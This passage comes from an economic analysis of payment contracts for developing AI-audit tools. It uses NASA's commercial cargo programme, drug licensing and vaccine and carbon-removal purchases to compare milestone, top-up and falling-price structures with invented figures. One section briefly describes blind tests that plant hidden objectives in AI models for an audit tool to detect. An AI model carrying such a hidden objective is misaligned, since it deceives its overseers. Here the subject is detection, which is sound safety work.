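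These results depend on the estimated chances of success. If the developer discovers after the first step that the prototype has only a 50 per cent chance of working, it no longer has a reason to continue, even under the balanced schedule. A cautious buyer would make the later payments somewhat larger than the break-even amounts.

### NASA's cargo programme

NASA used milestone payments to help private companies develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. The space shuttle was due to retire, and NASA wanted to buy deliveries instead of owning the vehicles. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's history of the programme, reports that the agency set aside $500 million and received 21 proposals. In August 2006 it signed agreements with SpaceX for $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler for $207 million. Milestones came about once a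 quarter. Orbital Sciences joined in 2008, after Rocketplane Kistler dropped out.

Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues (2013), in *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned*, list every payment to SpaceX and Orbital.

| | SpaceX | Orbital |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement signed | August 2006 | February 2008 |
| Original milestones | 22, worth $278 million | 19, worth $170 million |
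| Original payments up to the last design review | $224 million (81%) | $140 million (82%) |
| Original payments for demonstration flights | $15 million for three | $2.5 million for one |
| Milestones added later | 18, worth $118 million | 10, worth $118 million |
| Total | 40, worth $396 million | 29, worth $288 million |
| Reached the space station | May 2012 | September 2013 |

Both schedules paid most of the money early. SpaceX received $23.1 million for a project management plan and about $153 million for eight reviews of its requirements and designs. It received $28 million for two sets of engine tests and $30 million for completing three rounds of financing. Each demonstration flight earned it only $5 million, although a successful flight was the best proof that the system worked.

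In December 2010, NASA added $236 million to SpaceX's and Orbital's original awards, an increase of 53 per cent. SpaceX's new milestones paid mostly for ground tests and facilities, including $20 million for a test in a vacuum chamber. Orbital's new milestones paid for an extra test flight of its rocket, with $44 million due on delivery of the main rocket stages and $4 million for the flight itself.

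Lindenmoyer, who managed the programme, and his co-presenters credit the extra testing with helping SpaceX's capsule attach to the station on its first attempt. They add that NASA would have struggled to predict at the start how much money to set aside for such changes. A buyer of a safety tool will have the same difficulty, and may want to pay for more than a fixed schedule of payments covers.

### The company that failed

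Rocketplane Kistler had an impressive technical plan but weak finances. NASA's selection council was evenly divided between it and SpaceDev, which had a stronger business plan and a riskier design. According to Hackler, the financial milestones in Rocketplane Kistler's agreement, which required it to raise private money, partly reassured the official who made the choice.

The company did not raise enough, and NASA ended the agreement in October 2007, fourteen months after signing it. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013) puts the amount already spent at $32.1 million, about 16 per cent of the $207 million. NASA announced a new competition for the remaining money within a month. It chose Orbital partly because Orbital already had enough cash to finish development.

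The financial milestones limited NASA's loss because they tested the weakest part of the company's plan, its private funding. If NASA had paid only for technical progress, it might have spent far more before that funding ran out. A buyer that doubts that a safety company can survive could likewise make one payment conditional on outside investment or a first paying customer. But investors might support a company for its commercial products and care little about the safety tool, so this condition should not replace a technical test.

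NASA also kept some alternatives available at little cost. It signed agreements with five of the companies it had turned down, giving them access to its experts but no money. A buyer of safety tools could likewise offer unsuccessful bidders access to its test models without funding them.

### The purchases that followed

By the reasoning in the earlier example, the last milestone payments gave SpaceX and Orbital little reason to finish. They had much more to gain from selling flights. In December 2008, before either company had flown a demonstration mission, NASA ordered 12 cargo missions from SpaceX for $1.6 billion (about $133 million each) and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion (about $238 million each). Lindenmoyer and colleagues say that such a commitment makes it much easier for companies to raise money.

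A follow-on purchase can also fix the early schedule in the audit example. Suppose the buyer promises to order 100 audits at $50,000 each if the developer finishes the tool, and each audit costs $20,000 to run. The developer would earn another $3 million, just enough to make it worth building the prototype and finishing the tool. Agreeing on the price in advance also prevents hold-up.

The resupply contracts had fixed prices, with yearly increases built in because NASA expected costs to rise. But NASA again paid much of the money in advance. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that Orbital was on track to receive up to 70 per cent of the payment for six of its eight missions before completing a demonstration flight. The office criticised about $150 million in payments for the fourth and fifth missions, because Orbital's launch dates had slipped and NASA didn't need the rockets so soon.

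NASA replied that waiting to start building the hardware was the greater risk, because it needed supplies at the station. It still agreed to adjust payments when launches were late. It had already made payment for the sixth mission depend on a successful test flight of the rocket, but the auditors wanted payment to depend on a full demonstration, including the journey to the station.

A buyer that orders audits before a safety tool is ready has to decide how early to pay for them. Early payment lets the developer hire and train auditors, but the buyer may end up paying for auditors who have no tool to run. The contract should at least delay the payments if the tool is late.

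### Cost and delay

Lindenmoyer and colleagues conclude that fixed milestone payments gave the companies the strongest incentive to control costs and limit delays. The evidence is better for costs than for delays. NASA paid SpaceX and Orbital $684 million, and the companies paid more than half of the development costs, so the total was at least $1.37 billion. The companies also bore any overruns unless NASA agreed to add money.

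SpaceX also paid closer attention to the price of parts than NASA's contractors traditionally did. It made many components itself when outside suppliers seemed too expensive, and it used ordinary electronics, with some radiation testing, in place of the most expensive space-grade parts. The lesson Lindenmoyer and colleagues draw from Orbital is to build on existing designs, which lowers technical risk and could also lower costs. Milestones alone may not explain SpaceX's savings, because NASA also imposed few firm requirements beyond those needed to protect the station and its crew.

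The agreements with SpaceX and Orbital called for a demonstration in less than three years, but SpaceX took five years and nine months and Orbital took five years and seven months. NASA officials told the NASA Office of Inspector General that such projects usually take five to six years. Delay postponed a company's next payment but did not reduce it. If time matters more to a safety buyer than it did to NASA, its contract should reduce the payment for a late milestone.

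Developers of safety tools may also contribute less of their own money than SpaceX and Orbital did. Those companies could hope to launch satellites for other customers, and the state of Virginia helped pay for Orbital's launch site. A company whose tool has only a few possible users has less reason to pay half the cost of developing it.

### When the developer misses a milestone

When a developer misses a milestone, Dunn advises the buyer to first ask why. The buyer can then withhold the payment and go on to the next step, redefine the milestone, end the project, or reimburse some of the developer's costs. His advice concerns a flexible type of US government research agreement in which the two sides can freely negotiate the payment terms.

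NASA's programme illustrates several of these choices. NASA ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler but was more flexible with the others. Orbital switched early on from an unpressurised cargo capsule to a pressurised one, and two of its original milestones were removed from the schedule. SpaceX's agreement called for three demonstration flights. The second achieved everything planned for the third, so NASA did not require a third flight and still paid for all the milestones.

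Flexibility makes sense in research because the original plan may turn out to be wrong. If a new kind of AI model makes the planned test meaningless, the buyer and developer should replace the test. But a developer that expects the buyer to relax every test has less reason to prepare. The contract could allow one retest within a fixed period and let an independent expert decide whether a failure was due to the developer's work or to a change in the models. The buyer should also be able to cancel without a large fee. Otherwise it might keep funding a project it no longer expects to succeed.

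The first milestones can be easy. Dunn suggests that a buyer may need to pay for an organisational meeting, so that a small company can buy equipment that takes a long time to arrive. He also says a payment need not match the cost of reaching the milestone. A company that expects a valuable product at the end may accept milestone payments that add up to less than its costs, as SpaceX and Orbital did.

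### Hidden effort and hidden information

Milestones can also help with two problems that arise because the buyer knows less than the developer. One is moral hazard, where the buyer can't see how hard the developer is working. The other is adverse selection, where the developer knows more than the buyer about the project's prospects. *Shirking, Sharing Risk, and Shelving*, a study of university licences for early-stage inventions, presents theory and evidence that both problems, along with a wish to share risk, help explain why milestone payments are common.

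*Milestone Payments or Royalties?* (Crama, De Reyck and Degraeve, 2008) models a small company that licenses a drug to a larger one. The larger company does the remaining research and sells the drug. It pays the small company an upfront fee, a milestone payment if the research succeeds, and a percentage of sales as a royalty. The two companies may disagree about the drug's chance of success, and the larger one may pretend to be pessimistic to get a better deal.

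An upfront fee is worth the same to everyone, but a milestone payment is worth more to those who think success is more likely. In the model, when there is hidden information, the small company does better by taking more of its payment at the end of the project. Only a small company that dislikes risk should ask for both an upfront fee and a milestone payment. Hidden effort alone costs the small company nothing, but it can add to the small company's losses when the larger company also has hidden information.

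These results don't transfer directly to the purchase of a safety tool, because a tool's developer receives a payment when a step succeeds, while the developer in the drug licence makes one. The effort in the model also goes into selling the drug, and the nearest equivalent for a safety tool would be supporting its users after development.

The reasoning about hidden information still applies. Suppose a step costs $1 million, and one developer knows it has a 50 per cent chance of success while another knows its chance is 20 per cent. If the buyer pays $1 million in advance, both will accept. If it pays $4 million on success, the first developer expects to make $1 million and the second expects to lose $200,000, so only the first accepts. Paying only on success discourages developers that doubt their own method, but it also discourages good developers that have no savings, and it does not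 deter overconfident ones.

A payment on success also encourages effort that the buyer can't observe. If careful work raises the chance of passing from 40 to 60 per cent, a $4 million milestone makes that work worth $800,000 to the developer. A monthly payment wouldn't reward it. The buyer should therefore choose a milestone that the developer's effort can affect. If success depends mostly on luck, a large payment exposes the developer to risk without encouraging more effort.

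### What it costs to pay only at the end

Payments at the end of a long project have to be very large to influence a decision at the beginning. Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations*, estimate the value of drugs from how share prices react to news about them. They calculate that a buyer would have to promise to pay a small company about $109 million more on approval to make a project for immune conditions worth an extra $10 million at discovery, and about $469 million more for a cardiovascular drug.

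The calculation multiplies the payment by the chance of approval, then discounts it for the years until approval. A dollar promised on approval adds 9.2 cents to the value of a newly discovered drug for an immune condition, but only 2.1 cents for a cardiovascular drug. These estimates are imprecise, and Aryal and colleagues warn against using them to rank diseases.

Most of the difference between the early and late payments comes from the risk of failure. Across all small-company drugs, the chance of approval is 6.6 per cent, and a drug worth $2.16 billion at approval is worth $88 million at discovery. Adding $10 million to a drug's value at discovery would require a payment on approval of about $150 million, or 15 times as much, to allow for the risk of failure alone. Allowing for the wait as well multiplies the payment by another 1.6, to about $245 million.

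A promise of $245 million would cost the buyer about $16 million on average, because the buyer would pay it for only about one project in fifteen. That $16 million is worth $10 million at the start if the buyer discounts future money by 5 per cent a year, as in the model. If the buyer and the developer discount future money at the same rate and neither minds risk, paying at the end costs the buyer no more than paying at the beginning.

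Paying at the end costs the buyer more when the developer has to raise money on worse terms than the buyer could get. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on a project with a 50 per cent chance of success and waits two years for payment. If its investors want a return of 25 per cent a year, it needs about $3.1 million on success. Allowing for the chance of failure, a buyer that could have raised the money at 5 per cent would value that promise at about $1.4 million today, so the wait adds roughly $400,000 to the cost of the work.

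Milestones reduce this extra cost, but they require more information. A buyer that pays only for the finished product needs to be able to recognise success. To set milestone payments well, it also needs to estimate the cost of each step, which Aryal and colleagues could not do for drug trials. A buyer that can't estimate these costs well could set a fixed payment for the first step and ask for bids on the next after seeing the result. It would then be negotiating with a developer that had already spent money, so hold-up could return.

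### Passing a test by chance

NASA could see whether a capsule had reached the space station. It is harder to tell whether an audit tool works, and a useless one will sometimes pass a test by luck. Suppose testers toss a coin for each model to decide whether to plant a hidden objective in it, and the tool has to say which models have one. A tool that guesses will be right about half the time, compared with, say, 80 per cent for a good tool.

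| Test | Pass mark | Chance that the useless tool passes | Chance that the good tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 models | 14 correct | 5.8% | 91% |
| 20 models | 15 correct | 2.1% | 80% |
| 40 models | 28 correct | 0.8% | 96% |

If finding a method earns $6 million, a useless tool's 5.8 per cent chance of passing is worth about $346,000. If preparing an entry cost $100,000, a dishonest developer would gain on average from entering such a tool. It would gain more from repeated attempts, since twelve would give it roughly even odds of passing at least once. Raising the pass mark lets fewer useless tools through but also rejects more good ones. A larger test reduces both kinds of error, although the buyer has to pay for more test models. With 40 models, a useless tool's chance of passing is worth about $50,000, which is less than the cost of entering.

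*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem inside technology companies. An engineer who knows more than the employer about the quality of a new product feature decides whether to test it. The company launches the feature if it does well enough in an experiment. Because the experiment is noisy, the company sometimes launches harmful features.

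The engineer's pay on launch has the form β + max(αθ, −r). Here β is a fixed bonus, θ is the long-run value of the feature, α is the engineer's share of that value, and r is the most the company can take back if the feature turns out to be harmful. A milestone payment resembles β. The second term rewards the engineer for features that keep working and penalises the engineer for harmful ones.

When ordinary features are worth nothing, the best contract in the model is a fixed bonus with no share of long-run value. Better features are more likely to pass, so the bonus rewards quality, and it costs the company less than giving away part of the value of a very successful feature. When ordinary features are good enough to be worth testing, the engineer may need to share in the losses from harmful ones. If the company can take back very little from the engineer, no contract of this form gets the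 engineer to run exactly the experiments worth running.

In the model, a bonus can also discourage ambitious work. Some features usually fail but would be extremely valuable if they succeeded, so they may pass the test less often than a feature that does nothing. A bonus small enough to deter work on useless features will then also deter work on these. When the company knows little about the possible quality of features and cares mainly about experiments with high expected value, the best contract combines a bonus with a share of long-run value.

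Liu and colleagues did not model purchases of safety tools, and the engineer in their model runs only one experiment. A tool developer could try many versions or adjust its tool to suit the test, which makes false passes more likely. The comparison supports a milestone payment followed by payments that depend on later performance. But the long-run value of a safety tool is hard to measure, because nobody can count the disasters it prevented. The number of uses is a poor substitute for that value if AI companies prefer tools that find no problems.

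A second blind test is easier to put into a contract. The buyer could pay $4 million for the method when it passes the first test and the remaining $2 million when it passes another on newly trained models. If each test uses 20 models with a pass mark of 14, and the results are independent, a guessing tool has about a 0.3 per cent chance of passing both and the good tool has an 83 per cent chance. A single test of 40 models would reject fewer good tools. But a second test is better at catching a tool that was fitted to the first set of models, provided the testers plant different kinds of hidden objectives in the new set.

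## Testing the three structures on one example

The vaccine, carbon removal and spacecraft contracts differed in far more than their price terms, so their results can't show which structure would suit a safety tool. An invented example makes the comparison easier because only the price terms need to change. Suppose a developer offers to build a tool that audits AI models, and the buyer wants 100 audits a year for four years, or 400 in total. All the figures in this example are invented and replace those of the $8 million audit tool used so far.

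The developer spends $5 million on a design and then $5 million on a prototype, which has a 50% chance of working. If the prototype fails, the project ends. If it works, finishing the tool costs either $10 million or $30 million, and each audit then costs either $50,000 or $150,000 to run. For each cost, the high and low figures are equally likely, and the two costs are independent. Neither side learns a cost until the developer is spending the money. The example leaves out interest.

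A threefold range for unit cost seems reasonable for a tool at an early stage. Kremer and colleagues recall that the experts advising on the nearly finished pneumococcal vaccine found it hard to narrow their estimates of what a dose cost to make, even after interviewing consultants and people in the industry. The assumption that the developer knows no more than the buyer also fits an early-stage tool.

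A failed project costs the developer $10 million. A successful one costs $70 million on average: $10 million for the design and prototype, $20 million for finishing and $40 million for the audits. Since half the projects fail, the average cost is $40 million.

### The three contracts

Each contract below also pays $40 million on average, so the developer breaks even if it delivers everything.

| | Top-up | Falling price | Milestones |
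|---|---|---|---|
| Paid before the tool is finished | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million for the design, $5 million for a working prototype |
| Paid when the buyer accepts the tool | Nothing | Nothing | $25 million |
| Price per audit | $350,000 for the first 100, then $150,000 | $290,000, $230,000, $170,000 and $110,000 in years one to four | $100,000 |
| Buyer's total if the prototype fails | $0 | $0 | $5 million |
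| Buyer's total for 400 audits | $80 million | $80 million | $75 million |
| Buyer's average total | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |

The top-up contract is modelled on the vaccine commitment. Its tail price is $150,000, and a fund of $20 million adds $200,000 to each of the first 100 audits. The higher price therefore applies to a quarter of the audits, close to the 21 per cent of doses in GSK's vaccine contract. To keep the comparison simple, the buyer pays both the top-up and the tail price. The falling-price contract is modelled on Frontier's purchase from Charm. The milestone contract is modelled on NASA's cargo programme, with the price of later deliveries agreed at the start.

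### Who bears the overruns

The next table gives the developer's profit or loss if it delivers all 400 audits whenever the prototype works.

| Outcome | Chance | Total cost | Top-up or falling price | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype fails | 50% | $10 million | −$10 million | −$5 million |
| Low finishing cost, low unit cost | 12.5% | $40 million | +$40 million | +$35 million |
| Low finishing cost, high unit cost | 12.5% | $80 million | $0 | −$5 million |
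| High finishing cost, low unit cost | 12.5% | $60 million | +$20 million | +$15 million |
| High finishing cost, high unit cost | 12.5% | $100 million | −$20 million | −$25 million |
| Average | | $40 million | $0 | $0 |

Under all three contracts, the developer bears any cost overruns, because the buyer's payments don't depend on what the developer spends. Splitting the payments into milestones doesn't change that. If finishing the tool costs $30 million instead of $10 million, the developer is $20 million worse off. If an audit costs $150,000 instead of $50,000, the developer is $40 million worse off.

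As long as the developer delivers everything, milestones shift only part of the risk of failure and part of the financing to the buyer. The buyer loses $5 million when the prototype fails and pays $5 million less when it works. This gives the developer modest insurance, reducing the standard deviation of its result, a measure of spread, from $18.7 million to $16.6 million. The developer loses less in the most likely bad outcome, but it loses money more often under the milestone contract (75 per cent of the time compared with 62.5 per cent), and its worst loss is $25 million instead of $20 million.

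The top-up and falling-price contracts give identical results here because they pay the same total for the same audits. Only the timing of the payments differs, just as the size of the vaccine top-up affected only how quickly GSK collected its share of the fund. A total of $80 million is enough to get the developer to start, but the price of each audit will matter once the developer can choose whether to run the next one.

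### The developer's own money

Under the top-up and falling-price contracts, the developer receives nothing until it runs its first paid audit. Under the milestone contract, it recovers the cost of the design and a working prototype before the expensive finishing work begins.

| Developer's own money at risk | Top-up or falling price | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Lost if the prototype fails | $10 million | $5 million |
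| Needed before acceptance, low finishing cost | $20 million | $10 million |
| Needed before acceptance, high finishing cost | $40 million | $30 million |

A developer that can raise $30 million but not $40 million could therefore sign the milestone contract, but signing one of the other two would be a serious risk. Under either of those, it might build a working prototype, discover that finishing costs $30 million, and run out of money with a valuable tool half built.

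The contracts also differ in how quickly the developer gets its money back. The following table shows the developer's average total receipts minus total spending to date, in the cases where the prototype works.

| | Top-up | Falling price | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the buyer accepts the tool | −$30 million | −$30 million | +$5 million |
| After 100 audits | −$5 million | −$11 million | +$5 million |
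| After 200 audits | $0 | +$2 million | +$5 million |
| After 300 audits | +$5 million | +$9 million | +$5 million |
| After 400 audits | +$10 million | +$10 million | +$5 million |

Under the milestone contract, the developer has received all its expected profit by the time the buyer accepts the tool. The 400 audits add no expected profit, because the price of $100,000 equals the average unit cost. The other contracts pay the developer later, which makes the tool harder to finance but gives the developer a reason to run the audits.

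A developer could also give up earlier. Once it has finished the design, it must decide whether to spend $5 million on a prototype that has an even chance of working. Under the top-up or falling-price contract, a working prototype makes $80 million of payments available for further work that costs an average of $60 million, so an even chance of getting one is worth $10 million. Under the milestone contract, that chance is worth only $5 million, exactly what the prototype costs. A small piece of bad news about the prototype would then make the developer stop, after the buyer had paid $5 million for a design.

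An overrun during the finishing work is less dangerous. Suppose the developer has spent $10 million on finishing and discovers that it needs another $20 million. It cannot recover the money already spent. Under the top-up or falling-price contract, it can still expect $80 million from the audits for $60 million of further spending. Under the milestone contract, it can expect $65 million for the same spending, so it does better to continue under all three.

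### When the developer can stop delivering

The results so far assume that the developer keeps its promise to run 400 audits, even at a loss. Now suppose it can stop at any time without paying damages.

Frontier's contracts come fairly close to letting the developer stop without paying damages. Bebbington explains that they require no collateral from the developer and no replacement tons from other projects if its own falls short. Latitude Media, a climate technology news site, considered this leniency about shortfalls, delays and damages perhaps the most notable difference between the template and standard offtake agreements in other industries. But the template leaves the buyer's ordinary legal remedies in place, allows the buyer to seek an order forcing the developer to perform, and removes the limit on the developer's liability for wilful misconduct. Stopping without damages is therefore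 an extreme case, though it may be realistic when a small company has no money left to sue for.

If the unit cost is $50,000, the developer earns money on every audit under all three contracts, so it has no reason to stop. The table shows the results for a unit cost of $150,000.

| Unit cost of $150,000 | Top-up | Falling price | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits delivered | 400 | 300 | Almost none |
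| Buyer pays | $80 million | $69 million | $35 million |
| Developer's result, low finishing cost | $0 | +$4 million | +$15 million |
| Developer's result, high finishing cost | −$20 million | −$16 million | −$5 million |

Under the milestone contract, the developer loses $50,000 on each audit, so it stops after perhaps a few, once it has learned the unit cost. The buyer has paid $35 million for a finished tool that nobody is running. Under the falling-price contract, the developer earns $140,000, $80,000 and $20,000 per audit in the first three years and would lose $40,000 per audit in the fourth, so it stops after 300 audits. Under the top-up contract, it earns $200,000 on each of the first 100 audits and breaks even on the rest.

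The top-up contract works in every case only because its tail price happens to equal the highest possible unit cost, and the example assumes that a developer with nothing to gain or lose will honor the contract. If an audit cost $151,000, the developer would stop after the first 100. The buyer would then have paid $35 million, the same as under the milestone contract, but would at least have 100 audits.

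Kremer and colleagues warn of a similar problem with paying for capacity. A manufacturer could collect the money for a factory and then sell the factory for another use, or build a shabby one and abandon it. They conclude that if the contract can't prevent this, the donor has to pay for output instead. A buyer who pays for an accepted audit tool is also paying for capacity, but cares about output.

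The project costs $40 million and produces 200 audits on average, or $200,000 per audit. A buyer should sign one of these contracts only if it values an audit at $200,000 or more. That buyer loses at least $200,000 in value each time the developer declines to spend $150,000 on another audit.

The right to stop also changes what the buyer gets for its money on average, counting failed prototypes.

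| Average over all outcomes | Top-up | Falling price | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | $40 million | $37.25 million | $30 million |
| Audits delivered | 200 | 175 | 100 |
| Payment per delivered audit | $200,000 | $213,000 | $300,000 |
| Developer's profit | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |

A buyer that expected this could bargain for a lower price. If it cut the milestone contract's acceptance payment from $25 million to $15 million, the developer would break even again, and the buyer would pay $25 million on average. That is still $250,000 per audit received, because the developer must recover the cost of the tool from fewer audits.

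The milestone contract also fails to screen out the developers least likely to deliver if developers know more about their costs than the buyer does. Suppose a developer already knows that its audits will cost $150,000 each. It would expect to lose $10 million under the top-up contract and $8 million under the falling-price contract, so it would reject both. Under the milestone contract it would break even, because it could collect the acceptance payment and never run the audits.

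### Making the developer continue

The vaccine contracts relied on the manufacturer's promise to keep supplying for ten years (Gavi, *How it works*). An earlier draft, the Center for Global Development's *Model term sheet for Guarantee and Supply Agreement* (2005), would have required the manufacturer to keep supplying eligible countries with what they needed. Kremer and colleagues suggest penalty clauses to limit interruptions in supply, but doubt that long contracts with prices close to cost would be easy to design or enforce.

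In the audit case, damages of slightly more than $50,000 for each missing audit, or about $20 million for all 400, would make continuing cheaper than stopping under the milestone contract. But the developer may not have $20 million. When the buyer accepts the tool, the developer is $15 million ahead if finishing was cheap and $5 million behind if it was expensive. In either case, its earnings from the project can't cover the damages or 400 loss-making audits. A large company with other income could pay for either. For a start-up, the damages clause might only determine who gets paid first in its bankruptcy.

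Collateral would make the threat more credible, but small start-ups would need a lot of time and extra funding to provide it, which is Bebbington's reason for leaving it out of Frontier's contracts. A developer that had to set aside $20 million before starting would also lose the main benefit of the milestone contract, which is needing less money.

Another approach is to require the developer to make up for a shortfall in some other way. Orrick's *Make Good Strategies for Long-Term Carbon Removal Offtakes* (2026), a law firm's guide for buyers and sellers, describes clauses that specify what a seller must do after failing to deliver, and cautions that they should leave the agreement attractive to lenders. A carbon removal seller may be able to find replacement credits, but the developer of the only tool of its kind can't buy equivalent audits from anyone else. It also can't stockpile audits,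 because next year's models don't exist yet. At best it could let another team run its software.

That would keep the audits going, but it would also change who bears the overrun. If the other team charged $150,000 per audit, the buyer would pay $60 million for 400 audits on top of the $35 million it had already paid, for a total of $95 million, which is $20 million more than the contract price. The developer could stay and get the same result by threatening to stop unless the buyer raised the price to $150,000 per audit. A buyer that values an audit at $200,000 or more would probably agree. The finding that developers bear overruns therefore holds only to the extent that the buyer can enforce the contract.

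### When users want only half the audits

Now suppose the developer keeps its promises but AI companies want only 200 audits in total. The top-up contract has no minimum quantity, and neither does the milestone contract once the buyer has accepted the tool. The falling-price contract includes Frontier's take-and-pay rule, so the buyer must accept and pay for all 400 audits if the developer delivers them.

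| | Top-up | Falling price | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from a working tool, 400 audits wanted | $80 million | $80 million | $75 million |
| Revenue from a working tool, 200 audits wanted | $50 million | $80 million | $55 million |
| Developer's average profit from a working tool, 400 wanted | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Developer's average profit from a working tool, 200 wanted | $0 | $10 million | $5 million |
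| Buyer's payment per wanted audit, 200 wanted | $250,000 | $400,000 | $275,000 |

Weak demand hurts the developer most under the top-up contract. The developer loses $30 million of revenue and saves $20 million of running costs on average, which eliminates its profit from a working tool. Because the prototype might also fail, the developer now expects to lose $5 million on the project and would not have signed if it had known demand would be weak.

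The milestone contract protects the developer well against weak demand, even though it guarantees no sales. Since the audit price equals the average unit cost, selling 200 fewer audits reduces revenue by $20 million and total cost by the same amount on average. The low price gives the developer a reason to stop when costs are high, but it also means the developer has little to lose when demand is weak. Weak demand can still matter in a particular case, since a developer with a low unit cost loses $10 million of profit, while one with a high unit cost avoids $10 million of losses.

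Under the falling-price contract, the buyer bears the whole loss and pays for 200 unwanted audits. The two sides could do better by cancelling them. Suppose demand ends after the second year, when the buyer still owes $28 million for the remaining audits. If running them would cost the developer $10 million, it should be willing to accept $18 million to cancel them, which leaves $10 million of savings to divide. If running them would cost $30 million, a developer bound to deliver them would lose $2 million, so it would gladly cancel for nothing.

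The guarantee is also weaker for audits than for carbon removal. A company can take carbon dioxide out of the air whether or not anyone wants the credit, but a developer can't audit a model unless an AI company gives it access. Under a strict take-and-pay rule, the buyer would owe nothing for an audit that never took place. The developer would be guaranteed the $80 million in the table only if the contract counted an audit as delivered when the developer was ready to run it but no model was available. Otherwise the developer would bear the demand risk.

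### Which assumptions decide the ranking

The top-up contract ranks first on delivery and the milestone contract ranks last. This ranking depends on the prices chosen, and a buyer can choose others that reverse it without changing what it pays for 400 audits.

| Changed terms | Buyer's total for 400 audits | Audits delivered at a unit cost of $150,000 | Revenue if users want 200 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
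| Top-up: $500,000 for the first 100 audits, then $100,000 | $80 million | 100 | $60 million |
| Falling price: $250,000, $220,000, $180,000 and $150,000 | $80 million | 400 | $80 million |
| Milestones: $5 million on acceptance, then $150,000 per audit | $75 million | 400 | $45 million |

The developer has a reason to keep running audits as long as the price of the next one covers its cost. A buyer worried about the developer stopping should therefore compare the lowest price in the contract with the highest unit cost it considers likely. The changed milestone contract gives the developer a reason to run every audit, but the developer has to wait for $20 million that it would otherwise have received on acceptance, and it depends more on demand. The wait is necessary because a payment made before the audits can't also reward the developer for running them.

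A high final price can also draw political criticism. If an audit costs $50,000, the original top-up contract still pays $150,000 for each of the last 300, or $30 million more than they cost to run. The buyer agreed to this so that the developer would keep supplying audits if they proved expensive, but critics will see only the margin. MSF Access Campaign (2020), the arm of Médecins Sans Frontières that campaigns for affordable medicines, made a related complaint about the vaccine, arguing that poor countries might be unable to afford even the $3.50 tail price once they lost Gavi's support.

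The demand ranking depends much more on the guarantee than on the falling price. Without the take-and-pay rule, the falling-price contract would bring in $52 million if users wanted 100 audits in each of the first two years and none afterwards. If they wanted 50 a year for four years, it would bring in $40 million, less than the top-up contract. A buyer could also add a guaranteed quantity to the top-up contract, and the developer would then receive the full $80 million.

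The case for milestones gets stronger as the chance of failure rises. The next table keeps all costs the same and changes only the chance that the prototype works. It shows the total a developer would need to be paid for delivering everything to break even on average.

| Chance that the prototype works | Top-up or falling price | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $100 million | $85 million |
| 50% | $80 million | $75 million |
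| 100% | $70 million | $70 million |

If the prototype is certain to work, milestones help only with financing. If it has a 25 per cent chance of working, a buyer that pays only for audits has to promise $100 million, which could be hard to defend if the tool succeeds at low cost. The buyer pays the same on average under either structure, so the case for milestones depends on the size of the promise and the developer's ability to bear the loss.

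This comparison leaves out interest, which favours the contracts that pay late. If the developer's investors want the 25 per cent annual return used in an earlier example, each $10 million tied up for two more years adds about $5.6 million to the developer's costs. The top-up and falling-price contracts would then have to pay more than the milestone contract for the developer to break even, and the difference could be large for a start-up.

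The prices in all three contracts are also fixed, whereas the vaccine contracts allowed some adjustment. Gavi's *Inflation review* sets out how manufacturers could apply for a higher tail price in line with inflation. However, an increase of a few per cent a year would not be enough for a developer whose unit cost was three times what it had hoped.

Finally, finishing cost and unit cost may not be independent. A new kind of AI model could make the tool both harder to build and more expensive to run. If the two costs were always both high or both low, the developer would still break even on average, but the chance of the worst outcome would double to 25 per cent. Under the top-up and falling-price contracts, the developer would then lose $20 million in half of the cases where the tool works.

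## Adding cost sharing, price adjustments and early payments

In the last example, a developer that keeps its promises pays for every cost overrun under all three contracts. Added contract terms can shift part of these overruns to the buyer, but most of these terms also weaken an incentive or give one side a new way to cheat.

### Sharing development costs

US federal agencies can share overruns with a contractor through a fixed-price incentive contract. The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs US federal purchasing. Under FAR's *16.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts* (2026), the two sides agree at the start on a target cost, a target profit, a price ceiling and a formula for adjusting the profit. When the work is complete, they negotiate the final cost and apply the formula. A simple version is:

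price = final cost + target profit + s × (target cost − final cost)

Here s is the developer's share of any overrun or saving. If s is 1, the contract has an ordinary fixed price. If s is 0, the buyer reimburses all costs and pays a fixed fee. The buyer never pays more than the ceiling, apart from adjustments under other clauses.

The hypothetical audit tool costs either $20 million or $40 million to develop if the prototype works, so a reasonable target is $30 million. If the buyer and developer split any difference from the target equally, the buyer pays $5 million more than planned when development costs $40 million, and the developer returns $5 million when it costs $20 million. The buyer can add this settlement to the top-up contract without changing the price of an audit, and can share the running costs the same way, with a target of $100,000 per audit.

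| Developer's profit or loss | Top-up contract | Development costs shared | Development and audit costs shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype fails | −$10 million | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Low finishing cost, low unit cost | +$40 million | +$35 million | +$25 million |
| Low finishing cost, high unit cost | $0 | −$5 million | +$5 million |
| High finishing cost, low unit cost | +$20 million | +$25 million | +$15 million |
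| High finishing cost, high unit cost | −$20 million | −$15 million | −$5 million |
| Average | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Sharing only development costs reduces the developer's risk slightly. The standard deviation of its result falls from $18.7 million to $17.7 million, because the cost of running 400 audits is more uncertain. Sharing both costs lowers it to $12.7 million. Neither version helps the developer if the prototype fails, because the settlement applies only to a finished tool.

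Sharing audit costs also gives the developer more reason to keep delivering. If an audit costs $150,000, the buyer adds $25,000 to the price. The developer then makes a $25,000 profit per audit at the top-up contract's tail price, where it would otherwise break even. Under the milestone contract, it would receive $125,000 per audit and still lose $25,000.

The ceiling limits how much of an overrun the buyer shares. Suppose a separate contract for the tool has a target cost of $30 million, a target profit of $10 million to make up for the risk of failure, and a ceiling of $48 million. With equal shares, the price reaches the ceiling when the final cost is $46 million. The developer pays all costs above that, so it would lose $12 million if the final cost were $60 million. Makovšek and Bridge (2021), in *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, quote the Roman engineer Vitruvius on a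 similar Greek rule. The treasury paid for overruns of up to a quarter of the builder's estimate, and anything beyond that came out of the builder's property.

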